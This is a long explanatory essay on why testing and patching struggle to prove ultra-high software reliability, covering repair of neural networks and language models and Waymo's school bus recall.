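Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief as evidence arrives. If an observer with no useful prior belief sees software run for t₀ hours without failure, they should put the probability of another t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the software has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion.

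A stronger prior belief would help, but then most of the confidence comes from the belief and little from the test. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe in the million hours before starting. Littlewood and Strigini considered, as one way to justify such a belief, a development method with a good record. If the method has produced n ultra-reliable products in n attempts, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 percent, and in practice there is seldom much evidence that the ten products were ultra-reliable.

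Aircraft designers reach very small failure rates by combining independent parts, so some engineers proposed having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested the idea with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for every team. Testing may not reveal these joint failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and two fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would estimate the joint rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, over 300 times too low.

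### Diminishing returns

Littlewood and Strigini also analysed the failures of a command and control system whose developers were repairing it during testing. At the 40th failure, after 6,380 units of running time, they estimated the average time to the next failure at 289 units. At the 130th, after 74,364 units, they estimated it at 1,054. Total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold and the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold, which is roughly a square-root relationship. If it continued, a tenfold improvement would take about a hundred times as much testing.

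This happens because developers tend to find common faults first. As they remove these, the next fault takes longer to appear and removing it makes less difference. The best-known evidence comes from Edward Adams's 1984 study of faults in large IBM systems. Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, reports that about 2 percent of the faults Adams studied caused most of the failures. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

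Adams's data support patching early in a product's life, when a few repairs can prevent most of the trouble for users. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years has a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which may be tolerable by itself, but whether the remaining faults are tolerable together depends on how many there are.

### A model of repair at first sight

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose a system can fail in many different ways, and that failure type i occurs at a rate of rᵢ per hour. Developers repair each type perfectly the first time they see it. After T hours, the probability that type i has not yet appeared is e^(−rᵢT), so the average failure rate that remains is

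R(T) = r₁e^(−r₁T) + r₂e^(−r₂T) + …

Now compare two systems that both start at 0.01 failures per hour, or one every 100 hours.

| | 100 common types | A million rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each type, per hour | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Starting failure rate, per hour | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Repairs after 100,000 hours | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Remaining failure rate, per hour | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00999 |

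In the system with 100 types, rT is 10 and each type has a probability of e^(−10), or 0.000045, of remaining hidden, so most likely none is left. In the system with a million types, rT is only 0.001, so 99.9 percent of the types have yet to appear. Its developers have made ten times as many repairs but reduced the risk by only 0.1 percent, so a regulator who judged the two systems by the number of repairs would prefer the less safe one.

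A large fleet would eliminate rare failures sooner, because T counts the hours driven by every car that shares the repairs. A million cars would drive 300 million hours in a year, and by then only 5 percent of the million rare failure types would remain. But the developers would have had to diagnose and repair about 950,000 different failures, or 2,600 a day. This kind of patching repairs a failure only after it has occurred at least once, so the public would have experienced all 950,000.

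Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same argument about driverless cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He imagined two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise every million miles. The first car faces 100 types of surprise, so a billion miles of testing will show each type about ten times, and with luck the developers will fix them all. The second faces 100,000 types, so the same testing will reveal 1 percent of them, and fixing those will raise the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

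Koopman calls the resulting limit the heavy tail ceiling. In a heavy tail, very many individually rare events together carry much of the risk. The ceiling is the level of safety at which patching stalls because only those events are left. For example, a car might have 100 failure types that each occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and another million that each occur at 10⁻⁹. Patching over the first 100,000 hours would cut its total failure rate from 0.011 to 0.001 per hour. Over the next 100,000 hours the rate would fall by only a further 0.01 percent, and the developers could not have predicted this slowdown from the early progress.

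Nobody has shown how heavy the tail of rare cases is in real driving. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman said only that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by test driving and fixing each failure. He has since become more pessimistic. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), he writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and learned that there are too many rare cases to catch them all. He adds that they need to catch only enough for people to accept the remaining risk, but he thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

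The argument also depends on each repair removing only one failure type. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that rare problems differ in kind, so patching one does nothing for the rest. This is plausible for a rule that an engineer adds to ordinary code. But a network that developers retrain on wheelchair users at dusk may also get better at recognising wheelchair users at noon, or people pushing prams. If each repair in the million-type system removed a group of 100 related types, about 950 repairs over 100,000 hours would reduce the risk by 9.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If each repair removed 10,000 types, the system would improve as quickly as the one with 100 common types. How much patching can reduce risk therefore depends heavily on how widely each repair generalises.

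### Faulty repairs

Hatton cites Adams's finding that about one correction in seven is itself faulty. A faulty correction that only leaves the failure in place does little harm, because the developers will get another chance to repair it. If one repair in seven failed this way, the system with 100 common types would have an average remaining rate of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour after 100,000 hours, instead of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷.

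A repair that introduces a new fault is more serious. In the system with a million rare types, each successful repair lowers the failure rate by only 10⁻⁸ per hour. If one repair in seven adds a fault more than seven times as common as the one it removes, the average repair makes the system worse. Suppose the new faults each occur at 10⁻⁴ per hour. Developers find each one after about 10,000 hours and repair it, with the same one-in-seven risk of adding another. The number of these new faults levels off at about 17. After more than a thousand repairs, the system's failure rate is about a sixth higher than at the start.

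Littlewood and Strigini report evidence that some large systems do level off in this way, and that eventually a repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. They also warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. To be confident that software is even as reliable as it was before its latest failure, developers need to be confident that the repair added no new faults. As far as Littlewood and Strigini can see, that requires running the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

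### Failures seen only once

The system with 100 types of failure and the system with a million fail equally often at first. If the developers left both unrepaired for 100,000 hours, each log would contain about 1,000 failures. The first system's log would show each of the 100 types about ten times, while nearly every entry in the second's would be a type not seen before.

The number of types that appear exactly once can be used to estimate the combined rate of those that have not appeared at all. The probability of seeing type i exactly once in T hours is rᵢTe^(−rᵢT). Adding this up over all types gives T × R(T), which is the expected number of once-seen types. It follows that

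R(T) ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / T

Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. The log of the million-type system would contain about 999 failure types seen only once, and dividing 999 by 100,000 hours gives the correct rate of 0.00999 per hour. The other system's log would almost certainly contain no types seen only once.

Immediate patching distorts the count of failure types seen only once, because a repaired failure does not recur. Developers can instead count how often the triggering conditions recur, such as how often the cars meet another wheelchair user at dusk, if the cars' recordings show this. Even 100,000 hours without any failure would support only a claim that the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so a count of zero does not prove that the risk is zero. The count also depends on how engineers sort the failures. If they file every failure under "missed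 pedestrian", the log will contain no types seen only once, although the danger is the same. Even so, a regulator would learn more from this count than from the number of repairs.

### Can better methods close the gap?

Reliability growth models, the oldest attempt to learn more from a repair record, fit a curve to the times between failures and use it to predict the repaired program's current reliability. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such predictions are often accurate for modest targets, as long as the test conditions resemble real use. For very low failure rates, the models must extrapolate far beyond the data. Butler and Finelli add that a model which predicts well at moderate failure rates may not do so at tiny ones, and that there is no feasible experiment to check whether it does. Even at ordinary rates, according to the blog post *Good enough reliability models*, there is too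 little data to be confident that any of the many proposed models consistently predicts better than the others.

Modest targets are still worth having. Under a draft 1991 British guideline for nuclear power stations, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the exposure formula, about 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure, which many test laboratories could manage. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini would probably agree. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they stood by their basic message but denied having set a fixed numerical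 limit, since the reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few prior beliefs that assessors can defend, then assumes the most pessimistic prior distribution consistent with them. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, which few assessors could defend in detail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied the use of the conservative method for driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

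Suppose an assessor believes, with probability θ, that the software contains no fault capable of causing a certain failure. The pessimistic assumption is that otherwise its failure rate is just above the target p, where clean running does least to rule it out. After n failure-free hours, the probability that the software meets the target is

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

If θ is 0.9, reaching 95 percent takes about 0.75/p hours, a quarter of the usual exposure. For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that is still about 85,000 years. If θ is 0.5, it takes 2.9/p hours, so the prior belief saves almost no testing time. An assessor might justify a high θ for a short program that colleagues have analysed line by line, but it is very hard to see what could justify one for a pedestrian detector that is known to get some pictures wrong.

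Accelerated simulation reduces the distance a test must cover. Most hours of driving contain nothing dangerous, so a simulator can skip them and make hazardous manoeuvres more common. Engineers correct for this by weighting each simulated crash by the probability of its scenario in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulator. If a dangerous swerve happens once in 10,000 hours on the road and once an hour in the simulator, each crash it causes counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. Feng and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained the simulated traffic to create these dangerous situations. An earlier method from Mcity, a research centre at the University of Michigan, condensed between 480,000 and 160 million kilometres of driving into 1,600 test kilometres, according to Automotive IQ's *How much testing will prove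 automated cars are safe?* The larger figure is a speed-up of 100,000 times, which would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles to 88,000.

This is the most promising of the replies, particularly for collisions between ordinary vehicles, whose behaviour engineers can measure and imitate. But the weights can only correct for events the simulator can produce. If nobody has modelled wheelchair users, none will appear, however long it runs. Koopman makes this objection to both simulation and test tracks, saying that each "only tests things you have thought of". In 2020, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues developed a method that searches a simulation for failures and estimates how often they occur. It can find weaknesses in the driving software that its developers did not suspect, but only in situations the simulated world allows. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had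 made very long tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results could be trusted. If there is a 10 percent chance that the simulation omits something that would make the vehicle miss its safety target, no number of simulated miles will raise confidence above 90 percent.

Patching also changes the product, which is a problem for all these methods. Without some further argument, operating evidence applies only to the version that was running at the time, so the count of failure-free hours restarts at every update. If the million-car fleet ran the same software for a year without a failure, the record would support a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. With weekly updates, each version would accumulate only 5.8 million hours, enough to support a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. In the hourly table of IEC 61508, the first rate is at the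 edge of level 4 and the second is in level 2.

Developers can reuse safety evidence from an earlier version if they have good reason to think an update did no harm. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that the first version meets its safety target and 99 percent sure that each update keeps it that way. Without new evidence, and assuming that any harmful update makes the system miss its target, confidence falls to 86 percent after ten updates and 56 percent after a year of weekly ones. Tracing the effects of a change can justify the 99 percent for conventional software but not for a retrained network, so the network's developers have to measure how a repair affects everything else the network has learned.

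## What does a fix do to a neural network?

A good repair corrects the failure that prompted it and similar failures not yet reported, without changing the network's other behaviour. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) call these qualities efficacy, generalisation and locality, and call a repair's loss of accuracy on unrelated inputs drawdown. Generalisation and drawdown have the same cause in a neural network, as a network with just two weights can show.

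### Why a repair spreads

The toy braking network described earlier has two neurons, u for an upright human shape and w for wheels. The car brakes when u − 2w is above zero, so the weights are 1 and −2. A wheelchair user scores −1, so the car does not brake.

Training on that picture raises both weights, because both neurons are active in it. If each weight rises by 0.6, the wheelchair user's score becomes 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2 and the car brakes. But the network scores every picture with the same two weights, so all the other scores change too. Suppose the neurons can also give values between 0 and 1, such as u = 0.9 for a parked bicycle with a long coat over its handlebars.

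| Picture | u | w | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on foot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Wheelchair user | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Wheelchair user half hidden by a hedge | 0.95 | 0.9 | −0.85 | 0.26 |
| Parked bicycle | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1.4 |
| Parked bicycle under a coat | 0.9 | 1 | −1.1 | 0.04 |

The repair has also fixed the half-hidden wheelchair user, which nobody asked for, and the car now brakes for a coat on a bicycle. Both changes follow from how much each picture has in common with the repaired one. To measure this overlap, multiply the two pictures' neuron outputs pair by pair and add the results. Then

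change in another picture's score = change in the repaired picture's score × (overlap of the two pictures) / (overlap of the repaired picture with itself)

The wheelchair user's score rose by 1.2. That example's overlap with itself is 2 and its overlap with the coat-covered bicycle is 1.9, so the bicycle's score rose by 1.2 × 1.9/2 = 1.14.

A programmer could leave the weights alone and add a branch to the ordinary code that runs after the network, so that the car brakes if u and w are both at least 0.98. The system handles every input that fails this condition exactly as before, provided the branch changes nothing that other code relies on. The coat-covered bicycle still causes no problem, but the car still hits the wheelchair user behind the hedge.

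Weights of 1 and −0.95 would get all five pictures right, though by a small margin. Developers would look for these weights only if the coat-covered bicycle were already in their test set. Real networks have millions of weights and much more room for such compromises, but nobody can list all the pictures a network has to get right.

### Retraining

Developers who retrain a network add the failed cases to the original data and run the training again. Fine-tuning takes less computation because developers start from the existing weights and train only on a smaller, newer set. Training lowers the average error, so neither method guarantees a correct result for any particular picture, including the one that prompted the repair.

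Retraining changes which inputs a network gets wrong, even when the data stay the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compares two image classifiers with the same design, training data and accuracy (78.3 percent). Only their random starting weights differed, yet their results differed on 10.4 percent of the test pictures. Replacing one network with the other would therefore fix about 5.2 percent of the pictures and break another 5.2 percent, or one in 19. Researchers call each such regression a negative flip. Moving from AlexNet, a much older design, to one of these networks cut the error rate sharply but still broke about 3 percent of the pictures.

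Negative flips remain common in language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined six updates to openly available models. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points. But on one set of short programming tasks, depending on the update, the new version failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 tasks its predecessor had solved. After one update, a model that had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth answered "howler monkey". These updates were new releases, which change far more than a patch would.

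Fine-tuning on a small set can do a lot of damage. Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned an aircraft collision-avoidance network that violated one of its safety rules in some situations. Fine-tuning corrected all but 216 of 5,466 violations held out of the repair data, but it also introduced errors in 650 of 5,466 situations that the network had previously handled correctly. Even on the sample used for the repair, the number of errors rose from 3 to 181.

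### Provable repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method guarantees that a fix corrects the failures it targets. In many networks, a neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Changing one weight therefore affects both how much a neuron contributes and which neurons are switched on, so the combined effect of many changes is very hard to calculate.

Their solution is to keep two copies of the network. One copy stays fixed and determines which neurons are on. The other computes the values, and they change only one layer of it. For a given input, the output then changes in proportion to the change in any weight in that layer. In one of their examples, a network outputs −0.5 when it should output a value between −1 and −0.8. If d is the change in one weight, the new output is −0.5 − 0.5d, so any d between 0.6 and 1 works. A standard optimisation program handles thousands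 of such conditions together and finds the smallest change that meets them all, or proves that no change to that layer can. The method also covers some infinite sets of inputs, because it only has to check the corners of each region where the network behaves linearly.

On the aircraft network, provable repair broke none of the 5,466 situations the network already handled correctly and left 290 violations, slightly more than fine-tuning did. The guarantee covered ten flat slices of a five-dimensional space, because the method could not handle more than two dimensions at a time on a network of that size. After repair, an image classifier got all 752 photographs in a set right, up from 18.6 percent. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13.4 and 15.4 for two versions of fine-tuning.

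Fine-tuning did better on handwritten digits obscured by fog. With good settings, it raised accuracy on new foggy digits by 60 points and lowered it on clear ones by 3.2. Provable repair of the last layer gained 46 points on foggy digits and lost 5.9 on clear ones. With different settings, fine-tuning gained 37.7 points on foggy digits and lost 31.4 on clear ones.

Provable repair also needs someone to state the correct output for every input it covers. That is easy for a set of labelled photographs and for some general rules. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) repaired networks that discriminated between individuals, and reports that the correction generalised to as much as 93 percent of the input space. The rule that a person's sex should not affect a decision applies to any input, but nobody has written a rule that identifies every image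 of a wheelchair user.

### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Developers who discover that a network relies on a shortcut can try to remove the shortcut, which should fix many failures at once. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested what else changes when developers remove a shortcut.

They pasted photographs of cars onto street or countryside backgrounds and put another object beside each car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The network had to tell urban cars, such as saloons, from country vehicles, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background matched the type of car 95 percent of the time, and so did the object. The researchers then measured how far accuracy fell when one or both of these cues were misleading. These are the results for standard training and for one correction method, in percentage points:

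| What developers corrected for | Accuracy on typical pictures | Drop, misleading background | Drop, misleading object | Drop, both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 94.7 | none | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Object | 94.2 | 36.1 | none | 35.8 |
| Both | 89.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | none |

Correcting for the background more than doubled the harm from a misleading object. With another method, correcting for the object made the harm from a misleading background 3.9 times as large. The researchers found the same pattern in ordinary photographs, where networks had learned to associate a watermark with cardboard cartons. Training a network to rely less on texture made it rely more on the watermark.

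Li and colleagues also built a network with a separate final layer for each known shortcut and another layer that decides how to combine them. Its accuracy fell by 2.1 points with a misleading background, 2.7 with a misleading object and 5.9 with both. Designers have to know the shortcuts before they can build layers for them.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simple model in which cues add up:

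margin = strength of the real cue + strengths of shortcuts that point to the right answer − strengths of shortcuts that point to the wrong one

The network is right when the margin is above zero. Suppose the car's shape has strength 3, the background 2 and the object 4. A picture with a helpful background and a misleading object has a margin of 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. If developers remove the background shortcut, the margin falls to 3 − 4 = −1 and the network gets this picture wrong. The same change improves the margin from −3 to −1 when both cues are misleading. If they remove the object shortcut instead, the network gets every combination right, because the shape outweighs the background. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts never makes the worst case worse, although it can harm performance on particular groups of pictures. The table fits that result, since both partial corrections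 reduced the drop when both cues were misleading.

Tests on photographs of birds showed the same pattern. With both a background shortcut and a watermark shortcut, accuracy on the worst group was 66.5 percent. Removing the background shortcut raised it to 93.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3 to 93.5 percent. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2 percent. The corrections were therefore useful despite the Whac-A-Mole effect.

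Undiscovered shortcuts are the bigger problem. Alavi trained networks on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts and corrected for four. When only the other four were misleading, accuracy was 42.4 points lower than without the correction, and it did not improve significantly for any combination of those four. Mistakes in the repair data can also reduce accuracy. In the bird experiment, when the network was corrected for the background alone, wrongly labelling 5 percent of the edited pictures lowered accuracy on the worst group from 93.4 to 63.4 percent.

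### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a form of patching in which developers look for failures themselves instead of waiting for users to report them. They generate slightly altered inputs that the current network gets wrong, add them to the training data with the correct answers, train the network and repeat. Researchers have proposed many other defences against such inputs, known as adversarial examples, and most of those they later examined closely have failed.

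*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts two reviews in which testers adapted their methods to each defence. They got past seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, and all thirteen in a later group published between 2018 and 2020. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that have proved ineffective. These results show that a defence can pass its developers' own tests and peer review and still fail against someone who studies how it works. They do not give the failure rate of all published defences, because testers choose which ones to examine.

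Adversarial training has held up better under such tests, but it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not carry over well to other kinds of alteration. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, describes a cycle in which each defence counters particular attacks until new ones defeat it. *DeepProv* (2025) adjusts selected neurons, and in one test it raised accuracy on altered handwritten digits from 3.5 to about 74 percent while lowering accuracy on normal digits by less than one point. Repairs for one kind of alteration often helped with others, but less so as the alterations became more complex.

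### Editing language models

Model editing changes selected weights in a language model to replace a single fact. Suppose a model should answer "English" instead of "French" when asked for the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. The editor finds a layer where the model's internal representation of her name strongly affects the answer. If the layer has a table of weights W, receives a list of numbers k for the name and should produce a list m that leads to "English", the editor looks for a change Δ such that

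(W + Δ)k = m

The smallest change that does this also shifts the layer's output for every other input that overlaps with k, by the same rule as in the braking example. Practical methods add terms that preserve unrelated facts.

Early methods broke down quickly. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reported that a few edits could make a language model collapse, and *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found significant damage to general abilities after only 20 successive edits with one method. Newer methods last much longer. *MEMOIR* (2025) compared several after 15,000 edits, scoring each from 0 to 1:

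| Method | Recalls the edited facts | Handles rewording | Leaves other facts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found one reason for the improvement. Some recent editors rescale each new edit using running averages from all earlier ones. These editors stayed stable through 20,000 edits but collapsed when the researchers removed the rescaling. Edits even worked better in a model that had already received thousands. The older finding that edits inevitably degrade a model therefore no longer holds, though durability still varies with the method and the test. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured how well edited models followed instructions, and a new method's score on one model fell from 67.3 percent after 20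 edits to 59.2 percent after 40.

An edit can last without teaching the model the fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested edited models on negated sentences. After an edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother language to English, the models still completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine leading methods failed this test on all four datasets. When the researchers instead edited in the statement that her mother language is *not* English, the models again tended to answer "English", whether or not the question contained "not". The edits seem to have linked a name to a word largely regardless of the surrounding sentence. Earlier evaluations missed this because they contained no questions for which the new word was the wrong answer.

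### Fixes outside the network

Developers can avoid these side effects by leaving the weights unchanged. GRACE, which keeps its corrections in an external store, recalled almost every edited fact and affected nothing else, but it handled only 28 percent of reworded questions. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes a system that also keeps corrections outside the model. It fetches relevant text, adds it to the question and makes the model's old answer less likely.

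Other filters can only block an answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a veto for questions a model cannot answer from the information it has. The designers set its threshold on held-out pictures to limit how many correct answers it blocks. A veto works well for a chatbot, which can decline to answer, but an emergency brake has no equally safe default, because braking and not braking can both cause a crash.

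A rule outside the network can guarantee that nothing changes when its condition does not apply, but the condition must be one that ordinary code can check. Code can apply the rule "brake for any large object the radar detects", although it would also stop the car for an echo from a bridge. "Brake for wheelchair users" requires another network to recognise them, and that network would have the same difficulties as the original.

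### The case for patching

Developers can reduce regressions considerably by measuring them and working to prevent them. The simplest precaution is a regression suite, a collection of older cases that they rerun after every update. If 10,000 independently chosen cases all still work, the exposure formula given earlier supports only the claim that the update breaks fewer than 3 in 10,000 cases of the same kind. A suite also becomes less informative if developers keep adjusting each update until it passes, because the network may come to fit those particular cases.

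Training can also penalise regressions directly. Yan and colleagues added a term to the loss:

total loss = usual loss + λ × (a + b × c) × distance between the old and new outputs

Here c is 1 if the old network got the picture right and 0 if it did not, while λ, a and b set the strength of the penalty. The penalty for departing from the old network is therefore larger where the old one was right. On a standard set of photographs, this penalty cut negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, and the overall error rate rose by only 0.2 points. Giving more weight to pictures the old network had got right cut flips only to 5.72 percent on the same photographs, and raised them from 7.77 to 11.07 percent on pictures of plants and animals. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced flips further, to 1.70 percent, but needed about 16 times as many weights.

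Researchers have since developed other methods, including blending the old and new weights, which *RAGFlip* (2026) says can reduce flips while keeping an update's gains. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that resistance to altered inputs needs protecting as well as accuracy, since an update can reduce it. Keeping the old model as a backup has helped less. Sheng and Lu sent the 10 percent of questions that seemed most at risk back to the old version, but it got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right. As a result, only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. No single warning sign predicted regressions across all tasks and updates.

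Patching is most effective when developers repair a class of failures and have data that cover it. In the foggy digits case, a repair based on 100 digits improved accuracy on thousands of others. Larger models may need fewer such examples. In an experiment with spam filters built on language models, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the number of adversarial training examples needed to reach a set level of resistance was proportional to N^(−0.42), where N is model size. A model ten times as large would need about 38 percent as many. But when the researchers trained with a weaker kind of altered input, no model reached the target, whatever its size, so size did not make up for data that missed the problem. The 2024 study of successive edits, however, found that larger models lost more of their general abilities than smaller ones after the same number of direct weight edits.

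### How to tell whether a fix has generalised

If developers add 500 pictures of wheelchair users at dusk to the training data, correct answers on those pictures show only that the network has learned them. To test the repair, developers also need pictures they did not use for it, with other streets, other wheelchairs and other light. If the repaired network recognises the person in all 300 of 300 independent scenes of this kind, its miss rate for such scenes is probably below 1 percent.

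The test set should also include cases where the new answer would be wrong, such as an empty wheelchair on the pavement or a coat on a bicycle. Without them, a network that brakes for anything with wheels would appear to have improved. Developers should report each group of cases separately, because Li and colleagues' average on typical pictures hid large losses on unusual ones. Developers should also repeat the repair with different random starts and training settings, because the results of fine-tuning on foggy digits could vary widely with the settings.

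Even then, the tests cover only the differences someone thought to check. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that tests for known shortcuts do not show whether a network now uses meaningful features, and that removing known shortcuts can lead the network to exploit unknown ones.

A more direct test would use the developers' failure log. Suppose the log contains 1,000 types of failure, and the developers repair 100 chosen at random and hold back the other 900 for testing. If the repaired network also handles 300 of those 900, each repair has removed four types on average, and patching will reduce risk much faster than a count of repairs suggests. If it handles only five, the repairs have hardly generalized. The developers would also have to run the regression suite to count what the repairs broke. The test would still somewhat overstate how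 much the repairs help with failures that have never occurred, because those are likely to be rarer than the ones in the log and may have less in common with the repaired cases.

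## What has fixing failures in service done for driverless cars?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo repairs failures as they appear, with updates that can reach its whole fleet within days. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) as a recall, even if the repair is only a software update. These reports and Waymo's crash data show some of what patching has achieved on public roads.

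### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, and must wait until the signal ends. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no one in the driver's seat did not wait for such a bus in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached the bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media. Because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened already, and it opened an investigation in October.

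Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the cause. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the older feature then made the car drive on. This regression, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, came from the interaction of two parts.

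Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating why the cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a repair without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo tested the update and installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known event and the last car's update.

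The violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the account of Austin's school district, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses. On 20 November the district's lawyer wrote that five violations had occurred since Waymo reported the updates in place on 5 November. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, but that cannot explain violations after 17 November. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district had counted 24. The test included a variety of bus lights but few variations in streets, traffic or angles of approach, so a repair could work on all seven buses and still fail elsewhere.

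One of the later violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus picking up children on the other side of the road. The car then sent a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus.

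The car had stopped correctly, and the person gave the wrong answer. But the software had needed to ask about flashing red lights in clear daylight, which also shows a weakness in the software's recognition.

That month, Koopman argued in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation did not fit many of the videos. The recall describes cars that stop or slow for a bus and then set off too early, but many of the cars he saw did not visibly slow down. If he is right, there was at least one other fault. Waymo's update also changed other behaviour around school buses in ways the recall report does not describe, so the company may have known about more than one fault.

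On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. NHTSA will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not found that the repair failed. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The fact that most came after the repair does not prove that violations became more frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and the period afterwards may have been much longer.

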